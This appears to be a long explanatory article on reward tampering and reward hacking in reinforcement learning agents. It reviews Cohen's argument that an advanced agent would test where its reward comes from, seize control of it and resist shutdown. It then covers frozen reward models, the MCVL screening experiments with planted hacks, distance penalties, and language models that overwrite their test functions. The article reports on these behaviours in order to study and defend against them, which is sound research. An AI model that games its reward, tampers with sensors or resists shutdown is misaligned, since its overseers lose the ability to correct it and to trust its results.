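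2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes valuing information. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.
3. The agent has no overwhelming initial bias towards the box hypothesis. A chess program probably does have the corresponding bias. "Reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the planet Earth and a computer on it that simulates the game. But if an agent's work already requires it to understand cameras and computers, the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.
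4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

If assumptions 1 to 4 hold, the agent runs the test, and if assumptions 5 and 6 also hold, the result leads it to take over. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

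The theorem by Richens and colleagues that general agents contain world models gives the first assumption some support, but only for predictions about the world. Its agents receive their goals explicitly, so the theorem doesn't show that a capable agent must form hypotheses about where its reward comes from.

### What the test is worth

A small example shows that even a low probability for the camera hypothesis can make testing worthwhile. Suppose the box shows 0.6 while the agent works and 0.5 while it doesn't. The agent has 1,000 steps left, and it can't work while it holds up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. To test the hypotheses, it holds up the sheet for one step, then keeps holding it up if the reward is 1 or goes back to work if the reward is 0.5. The last column assumes the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%.

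| Plan | Total if the camera hypothesis is true | Total if the box hypothesis is true | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Hold up the sheet throughout | 1,000 | 500 | 505 |
| Test for one step, then decide | 1,000 | 599.9 | 603.9 |

An agent that is 99% sure of the box hypothesis would never hold up the sheet for good, but it still runs the test, because it risks 0.1 for a chance to gain 400. With N steps left, testing beats working when the probability of the camera hypothesis exceeds

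1/(4N + 1).

This is about 1 in 4,000 for 1,000 steps, but 1 in 21 for five steps and 1 in 5 for a single step.

Under Hibbard's rule for world models, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability. The camera hypothesis would have to be 12 bits longer than the box hypothesis to keep an agent with 1,000 steps left from running the test, and 22 bits longer for an agent with a million. The chess program's bias is easily strong enough to prevent the test. For an agent that already has a detailed model of the camera, it is hard to say which description is longer.

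Even after the test has refuted the box hypothesis, the agent's owners may switch it off when they see the sheet. If they do so at once with probability s, holding up the sheet is worth 1,000(1 − s) and work is worth 600, so the agent holds up the sheet only if s is below 0.4. Below that point, each percentage point by which it lowers s adds another 10, so it has a reason to keep strengthening its position. Cohen makes the same point with smaller probabilities. If defences against a comet would cut the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent builds them, using some of the energy that people want for growing food.

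An agent that wrote a 1 directly into the memory cell that holds its reward would still face this conflict, because people could shut the computer down. Cohen also doubts that other advanced agents could guard against such an agent. They would have the same reason to take control of their own rewards, so they would have no reason to refuse if a more capable agent offered to secure maximal reward for all of them.

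By this reasoning, an agent too weak to prevent its own shutdown should behave well, but Cohen doubts that the argument applies to such an agent. Language models in OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity test tampered by trying to fool their scorer, even though they could not have taken over the world. Whether weak agents behave well therefore depends on whether they plan ahead as carefully as the argument requires.

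### Designs that break an assumption

Cohen thinks the most promising approach is to design agents for which at least one of the assumptions fails. One example is a short-sighted agent, because a one-step test uses up a larger share of the rewards it cares about. Another is an agent that is sealed in a room with its operator and counts only the rewards it gets before the operator leaves. This agent might still manipulate the operator into rewarding false claims, but it gains nothing from events outside the room after the door opens.

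Cohen has also worked on *pessimistic* agents, which score each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. In the example, the test is worth 599.9 in the worst case and work is worth 600, so a pessimistic agent never runs the test. When all its options look bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it. However, the agent needs to keep treating the box hypothesis as plausible, and an accident could refute that hypothesis just as a deliberate test would. For example, the wind could blow a sheet of paper in front of the camera, and the agent would record the resulting reward.

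Cohen would prefer designers to use *imitation learning*, in which a program predicts what a person would do and does that. A *quantilizer* imitates a person at their best, for example by choosing only from the best 10% of what the person might do. Cohen warns that a good predictor never completely rules out odd actions. If the predictor gives these actions a one-in-a-million chance, a quantilizer that chooses from the best trillionth can pick actions that no person would take.

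Learning the goal from human behaviour instead of reward doesn't remove the ambiguity. The agent might infer that people acted to bring about good outcomes, or that they acted so that records of human behaviour would enter its machine. Cohen thinks the second explanation may seem less plausible to the agent than the camera hypothesis, but the agent would still have a reason to test it.

### What freezing the reward model preserves

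Designers could also freeze the reward model before the agent runs any test and have the agent plan with the frozen model. The agent then no longer treats reward as evidence about its goal. A test can't change how it scores its plans, so it has no reason to run one. Whether the agent tampers depends on what the frozen model computes.

If the model's only input is the camera image, it can't represent the box hypothesis. The agent will hold a sheet of paper up to the camera without testing anything, like the cleaning robot with a picture over its lens. Freezing the model makes this permanent.

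A model that scores the belief states of a world model, also called latent states, has more to work with. Suppose the latent state contains both b, the number on the box, and c, the number in the camera's view, and the reward model has the form

R = w b + (1 − w) c.

In every honest record b equals c, so the model fits the data perfectly whatever the weight w is. The learned value of w depends on how training started and which solutions the training method favours. When the agent holds up the sheet, b is 0.5 and c is 1, so the model gives a score of 1 − 0.5w, compared with 0.6 for working. The agent therefore holds up the sheet if w is below 0.8 and works if it is above.

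Suppose w happens to be 0.9. The frozen model scores the sheet at 0.55, and the agent works. Now suppose the model had kept learning, and the wind blew the sheet in front of the camera for one step. This would produce a record with b = 0.5, c = 1 and a reward of 1. Only w = 0 fits this record along with all the others, so training would push w towards 0, and the agent would start to hold up the sheet on purpose. A TI-ignoring current-reward planner has no reason to cause the accident, but it does nothing to protect the reward model from it. Freezing protects the model, but if w had happened to be 0.5, freezing would have preserved that value too.

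To determine w, designers need records in which the two numbers differ and the label is correct. They could cover the camera themselves, read the box and enter 0.5 as the correct reward, which would give them a record that only w = 1 fits.

| Input to the reward model | Can it represent the box hypothesis? | What chooses between the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | No | Nothing, since only the camera hypothesis is available |
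| Latent states, with recorded rewards | Yes, if the latent state tracks the box separately | The starting point and tendencies of the training method |
| Latent states, with labels for covered cameras | Yes, on the same condition | The labels |

Labels can introduce a new ambiguity, because the model could instead learn to predict what the labellers would enter. This is the same problem as the diamond in the vault. Cohen discusses a similar proposal, in which people press a button to mark a reward as not real. The camera hypothesis then becomes "the number that the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the data as well as before but is more complicated. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough such additions could make an agent disregard the camera hypothesis.

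### How MuZero and Dreamer learn to predict reward

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plays board games and Atari games by searching through imagined moves. One neural network turns its observations into a latent state, and another predicts the next latent state and the reward for each imagined move. Everitt and colleagues cite it as a planner that uses the internal state of a neural network as its belief state. Training adjusts the predictions to match the rewards, results and search decisions in stored games. The latent state doesn't have to reproduce the observations. In the box-and-camera world, it would need to contain c to predict the reward, but training would do little to make it represent b separately.

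Dreamer 3 also fits a reward predictor to stored experience. It then trains a policy on imagined sequences and uses that policy to collect more experience. In their usual form, both systems therefore keep updating on whatever reward they record, and no training step checks whether that reward was tampered with.

If the agent tampered successfully once, the act and its inflated reward would be added to the stored experience, and the predictor would learn from them. If the agent had never been in a similar situation, this record would be the only direct evidence about that situation. One record among millions might have little effect at first, but a slightly higher prediction can be enough for the planner to tamper again, and each repetition adds another record.

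This also undermines current-reward planning. Suppose the cleaning robot once raised the weight in its settings file to 100 and recorded the rewards that followed. If its latent state reflects the contents of the file, the trained predictor will forecast inflated rewards for every imagined future in which the file has been changed. The planner uses its current predictor throughout, but that predictor has learned to estimate R(S_t; Θ_t), the reward from whichever function is in force at each step. Planning with it therefore restores the incentive to tamper, which holding the function fixed was supposed to remove.

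A later version separates learning from acting. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduce Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent sees only the pixels on the screen. Training has three phases:

1. A world model learns to predict video, given the player's actions.
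2. The researchers add a *policy head* and a *reward head*, small networks that read the world model's internal state. From each point t in a recording, the reward head learns to predict the recorded rewards from step t to step t + 8. It does this by minimizing −Σ ln p(r_{t+n} | h_t), where h_t is the internal state and n runs from 0 to 8.
3. The policy practises on sequences that the world model generates, and the reward head supplies the rewards. Only the policy head and a new *value head*, which estimates the sum of later rewards, continue to learn.

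The reward head therefore stays frozen while the policy learns to maximize its predictions. (Training the whole network in the third phase helped slightly, but the researchers then have to keep training the reward head too, so that it can still predict reward.) The policy never acts in the real game during training, so it can't produce a record of successful tampering. Dreamer 4 also penalizes the policy for departing from the behaviour in the recordings, which discourages tricks that no recorded player used.

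This protects the reward head from the agent but not from flaws in its training data. If a player in the recordings had tampered successfully, the reward head would have learned to score tampering highly. If all the players were honest, the recordings can't determine how the reward head scores a covered camera. If designers let the trained agent collect new recordings and then repeated the three phases, tampering could again enter the data. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that learn while they act. They expect many of their results to carry over to offline training in some form, but leave the details to further work.

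### Does training produce agents that pursue reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the common expectation that training will turn capable policies into *reward optimizers*, which Turner defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would, for example, choose to receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any. The podcast's hosts put this objection to Cohen with an analogy to dog breeding. Someone who breeds from whichever dog in each litter does a trick best gets dogs that are good at the trick without ever having been given a treat they could want.

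Cohen replies that the word "reward" causes confusion here. An agent that must learn new tasks as they come up has to treat some of its observations, such as a game's score or a user's "that's great", as evidence about what to do. It can interfere with the physical route by which those observations reach it. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. He sees little disagreement about narrow tasks. He thinks saying that a chess program is convinced that reward comes from winning is the same as saying that it just wants to win.

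This reply is strongest for agents that keep learning their goal after deployment. Cohen answers that agents with a frozen reward model, which don't keep learning it, will be of limited use in some settings. He says the same about agents that learn the wrong goal. If a game's star has always been on the right, an agent may learn to go right instead of going to the star. A more capable agent would consider both possibilities and find out which is correct. But the agent in the box-and-camera example does this and ends up holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera.

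In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which excludes planners like MuZero that use a world model. A commenter in the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that there is no sharp boundary between model-free and model-based methods, because a model-free method can produce a policy that does model-based planning internally, and a model-based method can produce something that doesn't optimize reward. A planner with a learned reward predictor maximizes the predictor's output, which differs from the reward wherever the predictor is wrong.

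Human evolution seems to contradict Cohen's view, because natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet few people aim for this. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on what actually happens. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a world model can try out a policy in imagined situations before they occur, and Dreamer trains its policies this way. But the rewards in those situations come from the learned predictor, so training in them can't determine whether the box hypothesis or the camera hypothesis is true. It can only make the policy better at pursuing whichever one the predictor represents.

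### Byrnes on the learned evaluator

In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes also separates the reward function from what the agent uses to judge its plans. He considers *actor-critic* agents, in which a learned value function, the critic, estimates how much reward a plan will lead to. Training makes the value function approximate the reward function, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations, which an inventive planner will find. The actual reward corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function or to copy the agent to another computer.

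The value function can also keep an agent from tampering with its reward. Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug. Taking it would be good by the brain's reward function, but many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction take medicines that make alcohol or opioids less rewarding, which changes their reward function to agree with their learned judgement. An agent might similarly refuse to hold up the sheet of paper if its evaluator had learned to value what the box measures. This is less reassuring for programmers, because it is hard to predict what an agent that edits its reward function will end up trying to do.

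This protection weakens as training fits the evaluator more accurately to the reward. For example, a penalty for stealing looks the same in the records as a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes argues that the agent will eventually avoid only getting caught, because undetected theft still brings reward. He calls this *over-sculpting*, where the agent's motivations fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's errors. He counts wireheading as a special case.

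Fear of spiders shows how the same problem arises with a sensor. Suppose a reward function detects a spider in view but not one nearby and out of sight. An agent may at first avoid both situations because they have much in common. But as it learns that unseen spiders bring no penalty, it stops avoiding them, and closing its eyes becomes a way to feel better. Byrnes believes that the brain prevents this with a learned predictor that feeds into the reward function, so that believing a spider is near produces a real penalty even when the spider is out of sight. This resembles a belief-based reward function, except that the agent's other motivations keep learning from the penalty.

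Byrnes thinks that setting the evaluator's learning rate to zero after a fixed time is too crude a remedy for over-sculpting. An evaluator that stops learning early depends heavily on the order of its experiences, and it has to extend its concepts to new situations without further correction. He thinks it is more promising to block or limit only certain kinds of update in certain situations, although he expects this to cause some of the same problems.

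## Screening new experience with the current reward model: experiments of 2026

A reward model that keeps learning can start rewarding tampering after a single accident, while a frozen one keeps its initial errors. Opryshko and colleagues try to avoid both problems with *modification-considering value learning* (MCVL). The reward model keeps learning, but the agent uses its current reward model to test surprising new experience before learning from it. The test scores how the agent would later behave if it learned from that experience, so MCVL applies current-reward evaluation to learning instead of acting.

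### Two forecasts for each surprise

MCVL extends existing algorithms that store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. Opryshko and colleagues add it to DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and to TD3, a related algorithm for continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm. Each record in the buffer, called a *transition*, consists of a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Besides the usual value function Q(s, a), the agent trains a reward model R̂(s, a) to predict the recorded reward.

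When a new transition arrives, the method works as follows:

1. Compare r with the prediction R̂(s, a). If they differ by less than a threshold, store the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, copy the agent's networks twice. Train one copy for l steps on the buffer alone and the other for l steps on the buffer plus the new transition.
3. Run each of the two resulting policies k times for n steps, from the same starting states, and average its scores.
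4. If the policy that learned from the transition scores at least as high as the other, store the transition. If it scores lower, discard the transition and restart the episode.

The agent itself then takes one ordinary training step on its buffer, which also updates the reward model. The score of a run is

R̂(s_0, a_0) + γ R̂(s_1, a_1) + … + γ^(n−1) R̂(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) + γ^n Q(s_n, a_n),

where the last term estimates everything that happens after step n. Both R̂ and Q stay fixed during the comparison.

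One of the test tasks, Box Moving, shows how this works. The agent moves up and down a column of cells, some of which hold arrows. Stepping on an arrow moves a box in that direction, and the designers want the box to go up. A faulty cell at the bottom pays a reward of 5. To simplify the numbers, suppose that the reward model has learned to give 1 for moving the box up, −1 for moving it down and 0 for the bottom cell. The agent now steps on the bottom cell for the first time and receives 5. Over ten steps, without discounting, the two forecasts might look like this:

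| Forecast policy | Reward it would receive | Score by the present reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the transition: alternates between two up-arrows | 10 | 10 |
| Trained with it: alternates between the bottom cell and a down-arrow | 20 | −5 |

The agent discards the transition. It reasons like a TI-considering planner, but only about records. The base algorithm still chooses the actions, so the agent can still step on the bottom cell once, but MCVL stops it from learning to go back.

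### The guarantee and its error bound

Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π under the intended reward function, and let Ĵ(π) be its score. Suppose the score is never off by more than ε for the two policies compared. Then MCVL

- rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε,
- never rejects a transition that would raise it by more than 2ε, and
- loses at most 2ε when it accepts one.

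The factor of 2 arises because the method compares two scores. At most, the score is ε too high for the worse policy and ε too low for the better one, so the better policy always scores higher when the true difference exceeds 2ε.

The size of ε depends on the reward model and the value function. If the reward model is off by at most ε_R for any state and action, and the value function by at most ε_Q, then

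ε ≤ (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γ^n × ε_Q.

This bound assumes that the scoring runs use the true dynamics of the environment, and that the environment is deterministic or the number of runs is unlimited. Take γ = 0.9, ε_R = 0.1 and ε_Q = 2:

| Steps per scoring run | Reward model's part of ε | Value function's part of ε | Drop in true return that MCVL is certain to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.70 | More than 2.70 |
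| 20 | 0.88 | 0.24 | More than 2.24 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0 | More than 2.00 |

Longer runs help here because they replace the value function's estimate with the reward model's direct predictions. In general, they help when ε_Q exceeds ε_R/(1 − γ), which equals 1 in this example. Opryshko and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because the value function was not trained on the forecast policies. If the scoring runs take place in a learned world model instead, its prediction errors grow with each step, which limits the useful length of the runs.

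If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return at γ = 0.9 is 10, so a transition could lower the return by more than a quarter of that maximum and still pass the test. In practice the test is probably stricter than the bound, because both scores come from the same networks and starting states, so many of their errors cancel.

The guarantee is weaker in other respects. It covers one transition at a time and compares two forecasts with each other, not with the agent's original behaviour, so small losses could add up over many accepted transitions. It also needs the reward model to be accurate everywhere, including in states where the agent could gain by tampering. If the model is off by 1 at a single state and action, ε_R is at least 1, and the guaranteed threshold with 20-step runs rises to about 18. This is more than any possible loss, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The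 bound on slightly wrong utility functions by Tětek and colleagues has the same weakness.

### Seven tasks with planted hacks

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each task, the recorded reward contains a flaw that the agent can exploit. They measured true performance separately and never showed it to the agent.

| Task | What the designers want | Planted hack |
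|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push the box up | A bottom cell pays 5, and the way to keep collecting it pushes the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a punishment cell | The cell lies on the shortest path and costs reward only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Keep the tomatoes watered as they randomly dry out | Stepping on a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
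| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds to the goal area, not rocks | A switch changes the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to 10 per step |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm's tip to a target that changes each episode | Holding the tip in a small fixed region for 15 steps pays 50 once |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot walk forward | Hitting the ground hard while moving fast pays 10 times the contact force |
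| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run forward | Running fast with the front tip close to the ground pays 1 per millimetre below a set height |

Tomato Watering involves sensor tampering, and the hacks in Ant and HalfCheetah imitate real sensor faults. In legged robots, for example, hard impacts can overload the motion sensor and make the robot seem faster than it is. The switch in Rocks and Diamonds changes the reward function, as the parameter tiles did on the original board. Absent Supervisor is closer to a misspecified reward, since the recorded reward leaves out something the designers want the agent to avoid.

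Before the test, the agent needs experience that contains no hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this experience in a *safe* version of each task, with the bucket or switch removed, or with the supervisor always present. For the robots, they recorded random movements in the full task, because random movements almost never trigger the hacks.

The experiments compared MCVL with the ordinary algorithm, with a *frozen policy* that stops learning after the safe phase, and with an *oracle*, which is the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Each method ran ten times per task with different random seeds.

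The ordinary algorithms learned to hack the reward. MCVL ended up close to the oracle in all seven tasks, although it never saw the true reward. The frozen policy did much worse than MCVL on the robot tasks, so MCVL was doing more than preserving what the agent had learned before the test. In Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, MCVL reached good performance sooner than the oracle. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that, early in training, rejecting transitions that would sharply change behaviour may act as a gentler curriculum.

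Opryshko and colleagues also built a control version of Box Moving in which a reward of 5 lies at the top, where collecting it doesn't interfere with pushing the box up. In this version, MCVL accepted every transition and learned the best policy. This rules out the explanation that MCVL just rejects unexpectedly high rewards.

The final scores appear as curves with confidence intervals, so "close to the oracle" means the intervals overlap over ten runs. Individual runs varied more. In Ant, two of the ten MCVL runs ended below the worst oracle run, and in HalfCheetah one did. MCVL's average in HalfCheetah was also slightly below the oracle's, possibly because it sometimes rejected harmless transitions or because its restarts interrupted learning.

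### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers varied the method in Box Moving to find out what makes it work. Without any training in the safe version, MCVL hacked as much as the ordinary algorithm, because its reward model had learned nothing that would count against the bottom cell. With 100 training steps in the safe version, some runs avoided the hack. With 300 steps all of them did, even though most had not yet found the best policy for the safe version. The reward model therefore has to rank the hack below doing the task as intended, but the agent doesn't have to be good at the task yet.

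The forecasts must also cover enough training steps. One variant compared the policy before and after a single step, but it didn't reliably prevent hacking because a single step rarely changes what the agent does. By the time the agent's behaviour changes, the value function already rates the hack highly and the reward model has learned the bonus, so neither can be used to reject it. In Box Moving, the full method trains each copy for 500 steps. With too few steps, the method accepted some harmful transitions, and the agent still learned to hack, only more slowly.

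This may be partly because MCVL keeps a transition when both policies score the same. Two policies that have not yet diverged will score the same, whatever effect the transition would eventually have.

Two simpler ways to handle suspicious transitions did worse. Discarding every transition with a surprising reward also throws away useful information, and the agent never reached the best policy. Keeping harmful transitions but replacing their rewards with a large penalty makes the forecast copies less likely to try the hack, so the next harmful transition no longer changes the forecast and MCVL does not detect it. Skipping the check for unsurprising transitions saved time without making the results worse.

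Early versions of the method failed in ways that show how easily such a comparison can go wrong:

- The researchers first compared the agent's present policy with a single copy trained on the new transition. The copy sometimes scored higher simply because it had trained for longer. Training a second copy without the transition solved this.
- With short scoring runs, an honest policy that had to cross several low-reward states sometimes scored below a hacking policy that stayed where it was.
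- In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent cannot get a rock out of the goal area again. If scoring began after the rock was in, both policies scored the same, so the researchers had to start every run from the beginning of the episode.

### How far a frozen reward model gets

In the most informative comparison, Opryshko and colleagues removed the screening test. They froze the reward model after the safe phase, let the agent learn from every transition and replaced the recorded rewards with the frozen model's predictions. This matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks (Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds and the three robot tasks), so most of the benefit in those tasks is available without forecasts. A reward model trained only on data without bonuses doesn't predict them, so the agent has little reason to pursue them.

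In Absent Supervisor, nine of ten runs with the frozen model ended below the worst oracle run, while MCVL stayed at the oracle's level. The frozen model had never seen the board without a supervisor, because the safe version always has one, and its predictions there were wrong. In Tomato Watering, the frozen model also led to hacking, but the comparison isn't fair because MCVL had a special world model that the frozen design could not use.

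The frozen model did well on average in Ant, but in one run the policy exploited errors in the model, raising its predicted return far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. MCVL is less vulnerable to this problem because its agent learns from recorded rewards and uses the reward model only to compare forecasts.

Besides the test, the two designs therefore differ in that MCVL's reward model keeps learning from accepted transitions and its value function learns from recorded rewards. Any of these differences could explain its success in Absent Supervisor. The researchers could not vary them one at a time, because a reward model that keeps learning without a test would learn the bonus.

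MCVL also had trouble with unfamiliar inputs. It caught harmful transitions less consistently when the researchers displayed ten supervisors instead of one in Absent Supervisor, a purely visual change. The same happened when they removed two walls after the safe phase, although the agent could then learn a better route that avoids the punishment cell.

### Clean data, true dynamics and an undeluded model

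MCVL depends on clean starting data. To build the safe gridworlds, the researchers had to know what the hack was, and designers who know that can often repair the task instead. The robot experiments are more realistic in this respect because random movements supplied the clean data, but this works only for hacks that are hard to find by accident. In Reacher, the ordinary algorithm discovered the bonus when the target happened to lie inside the fixed region, and MCVL already had a reward model to evaluate it by that point.

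The method also protects whatever the reward model has learned, right or wrong. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting model can entrench bad preferences. Suppose the agent has learned that rocks are valuable, and a user corrects its reward function so that the next rock brings an unexpected −1. A copy trained on that transition would leave the rocks alone, the current reward model would score this as a loss, and MCVL would discard the correction. The TI-considering planner also resists correction, but by walking around the user rather than refusing to learn from them.

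MCVL does not filter out hacks that the reward model already scores highly. In Coast Runners, for example, a model trained on ordinary play would score hitting the green blocks highly, so MCVL would accept transitions from a boat going in circles to hit them. Such transitions might not even trigger a check, because the model would already predict their rewards. Opryshko and colleagues describe the method as complementary to better reward design.

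The world model matters as much as the reward model. In every main experiment, the scoring runs used the environment's true dynamics. This is easy in a simulator, which can run a hacking policy and then reset. On a physical robot, it would mean carrying out both forecast policies, even if one causes damage. A learned world model would avoid this. In Box Moving, a small network trained on 50 episodes of random movement worked as well as the true dynamics. Both policies run in the same model, so its predictions only need to be accurate enough to rank them correctly. The researchers leave learned models for more complex environments to future work.

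In Tomato Watering, even a model that perfectly predicted the agent's observations would not prevent the hack. It would correctly predict that every cell looks watered after a visit to the bucket, and the reward model would score that highly. MCVL avoids the hack only because the researchers supply a world model that tracks the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. The experiment supports the argument that scoring real states removes the incentive for sensor tampering, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn a world model that tracks those states.

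Checking also takes a lot of computation. Each check requires 2l training steps and 2kn simulated steps. For Ant and HalfCheetah, that is 20,000 training steps, or 2% of a full run of one million steps, plus 200,000 simulated steps. The method is practical only because most transitions don't trigger a check.

| Robot task | Ordinary TD3 | With MCVL | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 75 minutes | 135 minutes | 1.8 times |
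| Ant | 68 minutes | 206 minutes | 3.0 times |
| HalfCheetah | 65 minutes | 272 minutes | 4.2 times |

None of the seven tasks lets the agent alter the replay buffer, the reward model or the program that compares the forecasts. An agent that could do so might disable the test with one action, and MCVL doesn't screen actions.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A common alternative is to penalize the agent for straying from a policy that the designers trust. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives this approach a theoretical basis. The paper defines a *proxy* as a reward function that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

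Their remedy compares *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure μ_π(s, a) is the discounted share of time it spends in state s taking action a. The agent maximizes

J(π) − λ D(μ_π ‖ μ_base),

where J(π) is the return under the proxy, D measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Language-model training commonly penalizes differences between the policies' action probabilities instead. Comparing occupancy measures also takes into account where the actions lead, since one unusual action can take the agent somewhere the base policy never goes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, the objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They report that it worked better than action-based penalties in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and training a language model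 from human feedback.

The penalty must be stronger when the correlation r between proxy and true reward is weaker. Liu, Sun and Zheng's *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the strength as λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. For example, λ is 0.8σ when the correlation is 0.6 and 0.6σ when it is 0.8.

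Opryshko and colleagues argue that such a penalty often can't separate hacking from real improvement. Suppose the trusted policy earns a proxy return of 4, the best honest policy earns 10 at a distance of 2 from it, and the hacking policy earns 40 at a distance of 3. With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the honest policy beats the trusted one only if 10 − 2λ > 4, so λ must be below 3. It beats the hacking policy only if 10 − 2λ > 40 − 3λ, so λ must be above 30. No λ satisfies both conditions. If the hacking policy earned only 12, any λ between 2 and 3 would work.

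The experiments tested how often a suitable λ exists by training a trusted, an honest and a hacking policy for each gridworld, with ten seeds each. The frozen policy served as the trusted one and the oracle as the honest one. The experiments used two ways of making the policies slightly random and two measures of distance. The table gives the share of seeds for which some λ ranks the honest policy first.

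| Randomness and distance measure | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, Kullback-Leibler | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, Kullback-Leibler | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a rock gives a reward of 10 after the switch and a diamond gives 1, no penalty worked. The results for Absent Supervisor and Box Moving depend heavily on how the researchers randomized the policies.

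This test is harder than the problem Laidlaw and colleagues set out to solve, since their theorem guarantees an improvement on the base policy, not the performance of an oracle. The test also ranks only three finished policies, and training with the penalty could produce a different one that improves on the trusted policy without hacking. Opryshko and colleagues did not train agents with the penalty on these boards, and they did not try MCVL in the four settings that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The comparison shows that a distance penalty can fail when hacking yields far more reward than the intended behavior, but it does not show which method is better in general.

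A distance penalty requires a base policy worth staying close to, which a robot that has only moved at random doesn't have. MCVL can start from random movements, but it needs a world model for scoring, and each check takes extra computation.

### Replications and language models

Opryshko and colleagues released their code and were scheduled to present their work at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026. By early October, no one appears to have published an independent replication or tested the method on language-model agents. Two studies came close to such a test and suggest what problems it would face.

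Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted gridworlds, including Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, into text and tested four language models on them. Even without training on these tasks, the models often received recorded rewards much higher than their true performance. GPT-5-mini averaged a recorded reward of 28.1 and a true score of 13.4 in Absent Supervisor, and 13.3 and 3.4 in Tomato Watering. Training smaller models on the recorded reward widened the gap.

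The prompts didn't tell the models what the task was, so some of this may be confusion rather than hacking. In another of the gridworlds, stating the goal raised one model's true score from −9 to 22, still well short of the best model's 48. But if a language model takes the shortcut before any training on the task, screening new experience comes too late to prevent it. MCVL assumes the agent starts out honest and learns to hack from experience.

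*Steering RL Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, screens experience during the training of a language model, using a monitor instead of forecasts. The model, Qwen3-4B, learned to solve programming problems and could also cheat by overwriting the function that tests its answers. Without intervention, it cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems after training. In separate experiments, the researchers removed the samples that a monitor flagged as cheating or penalized them. With a monitor that was always right, removal reduced cheating to 0.9% and penalties reduced it to about 0%. Penalties also prevented more cheating than removal did when the monitor made mistakes, but they reduced programming ability more.

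This is the reverse of the result in Box Moving, where discarding harmful transitions worked better than penalizing them. The difference makes sense because penalties interfere with MCVL's forecasts, and the monitor doesn't use forecasts. In the language-model experiment, some samples overwrote the test function but also solved the problem. The monitor didn't count these as cheating, so they stayed in the training data, and overwriting became more common. MCVL could also miss such samples, because a correct solution earns the reward that the model predicts and so would not trigger a check.

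Forecasting might catch what a monitor misses, since it evaluates the behaviour a sample leads to, not just the sample. But each check would require training two copies of the language model and scoring their outputs with the reward model. If the reward model can't distinguish a passed test from an overwritten one, it would score both copies alike.
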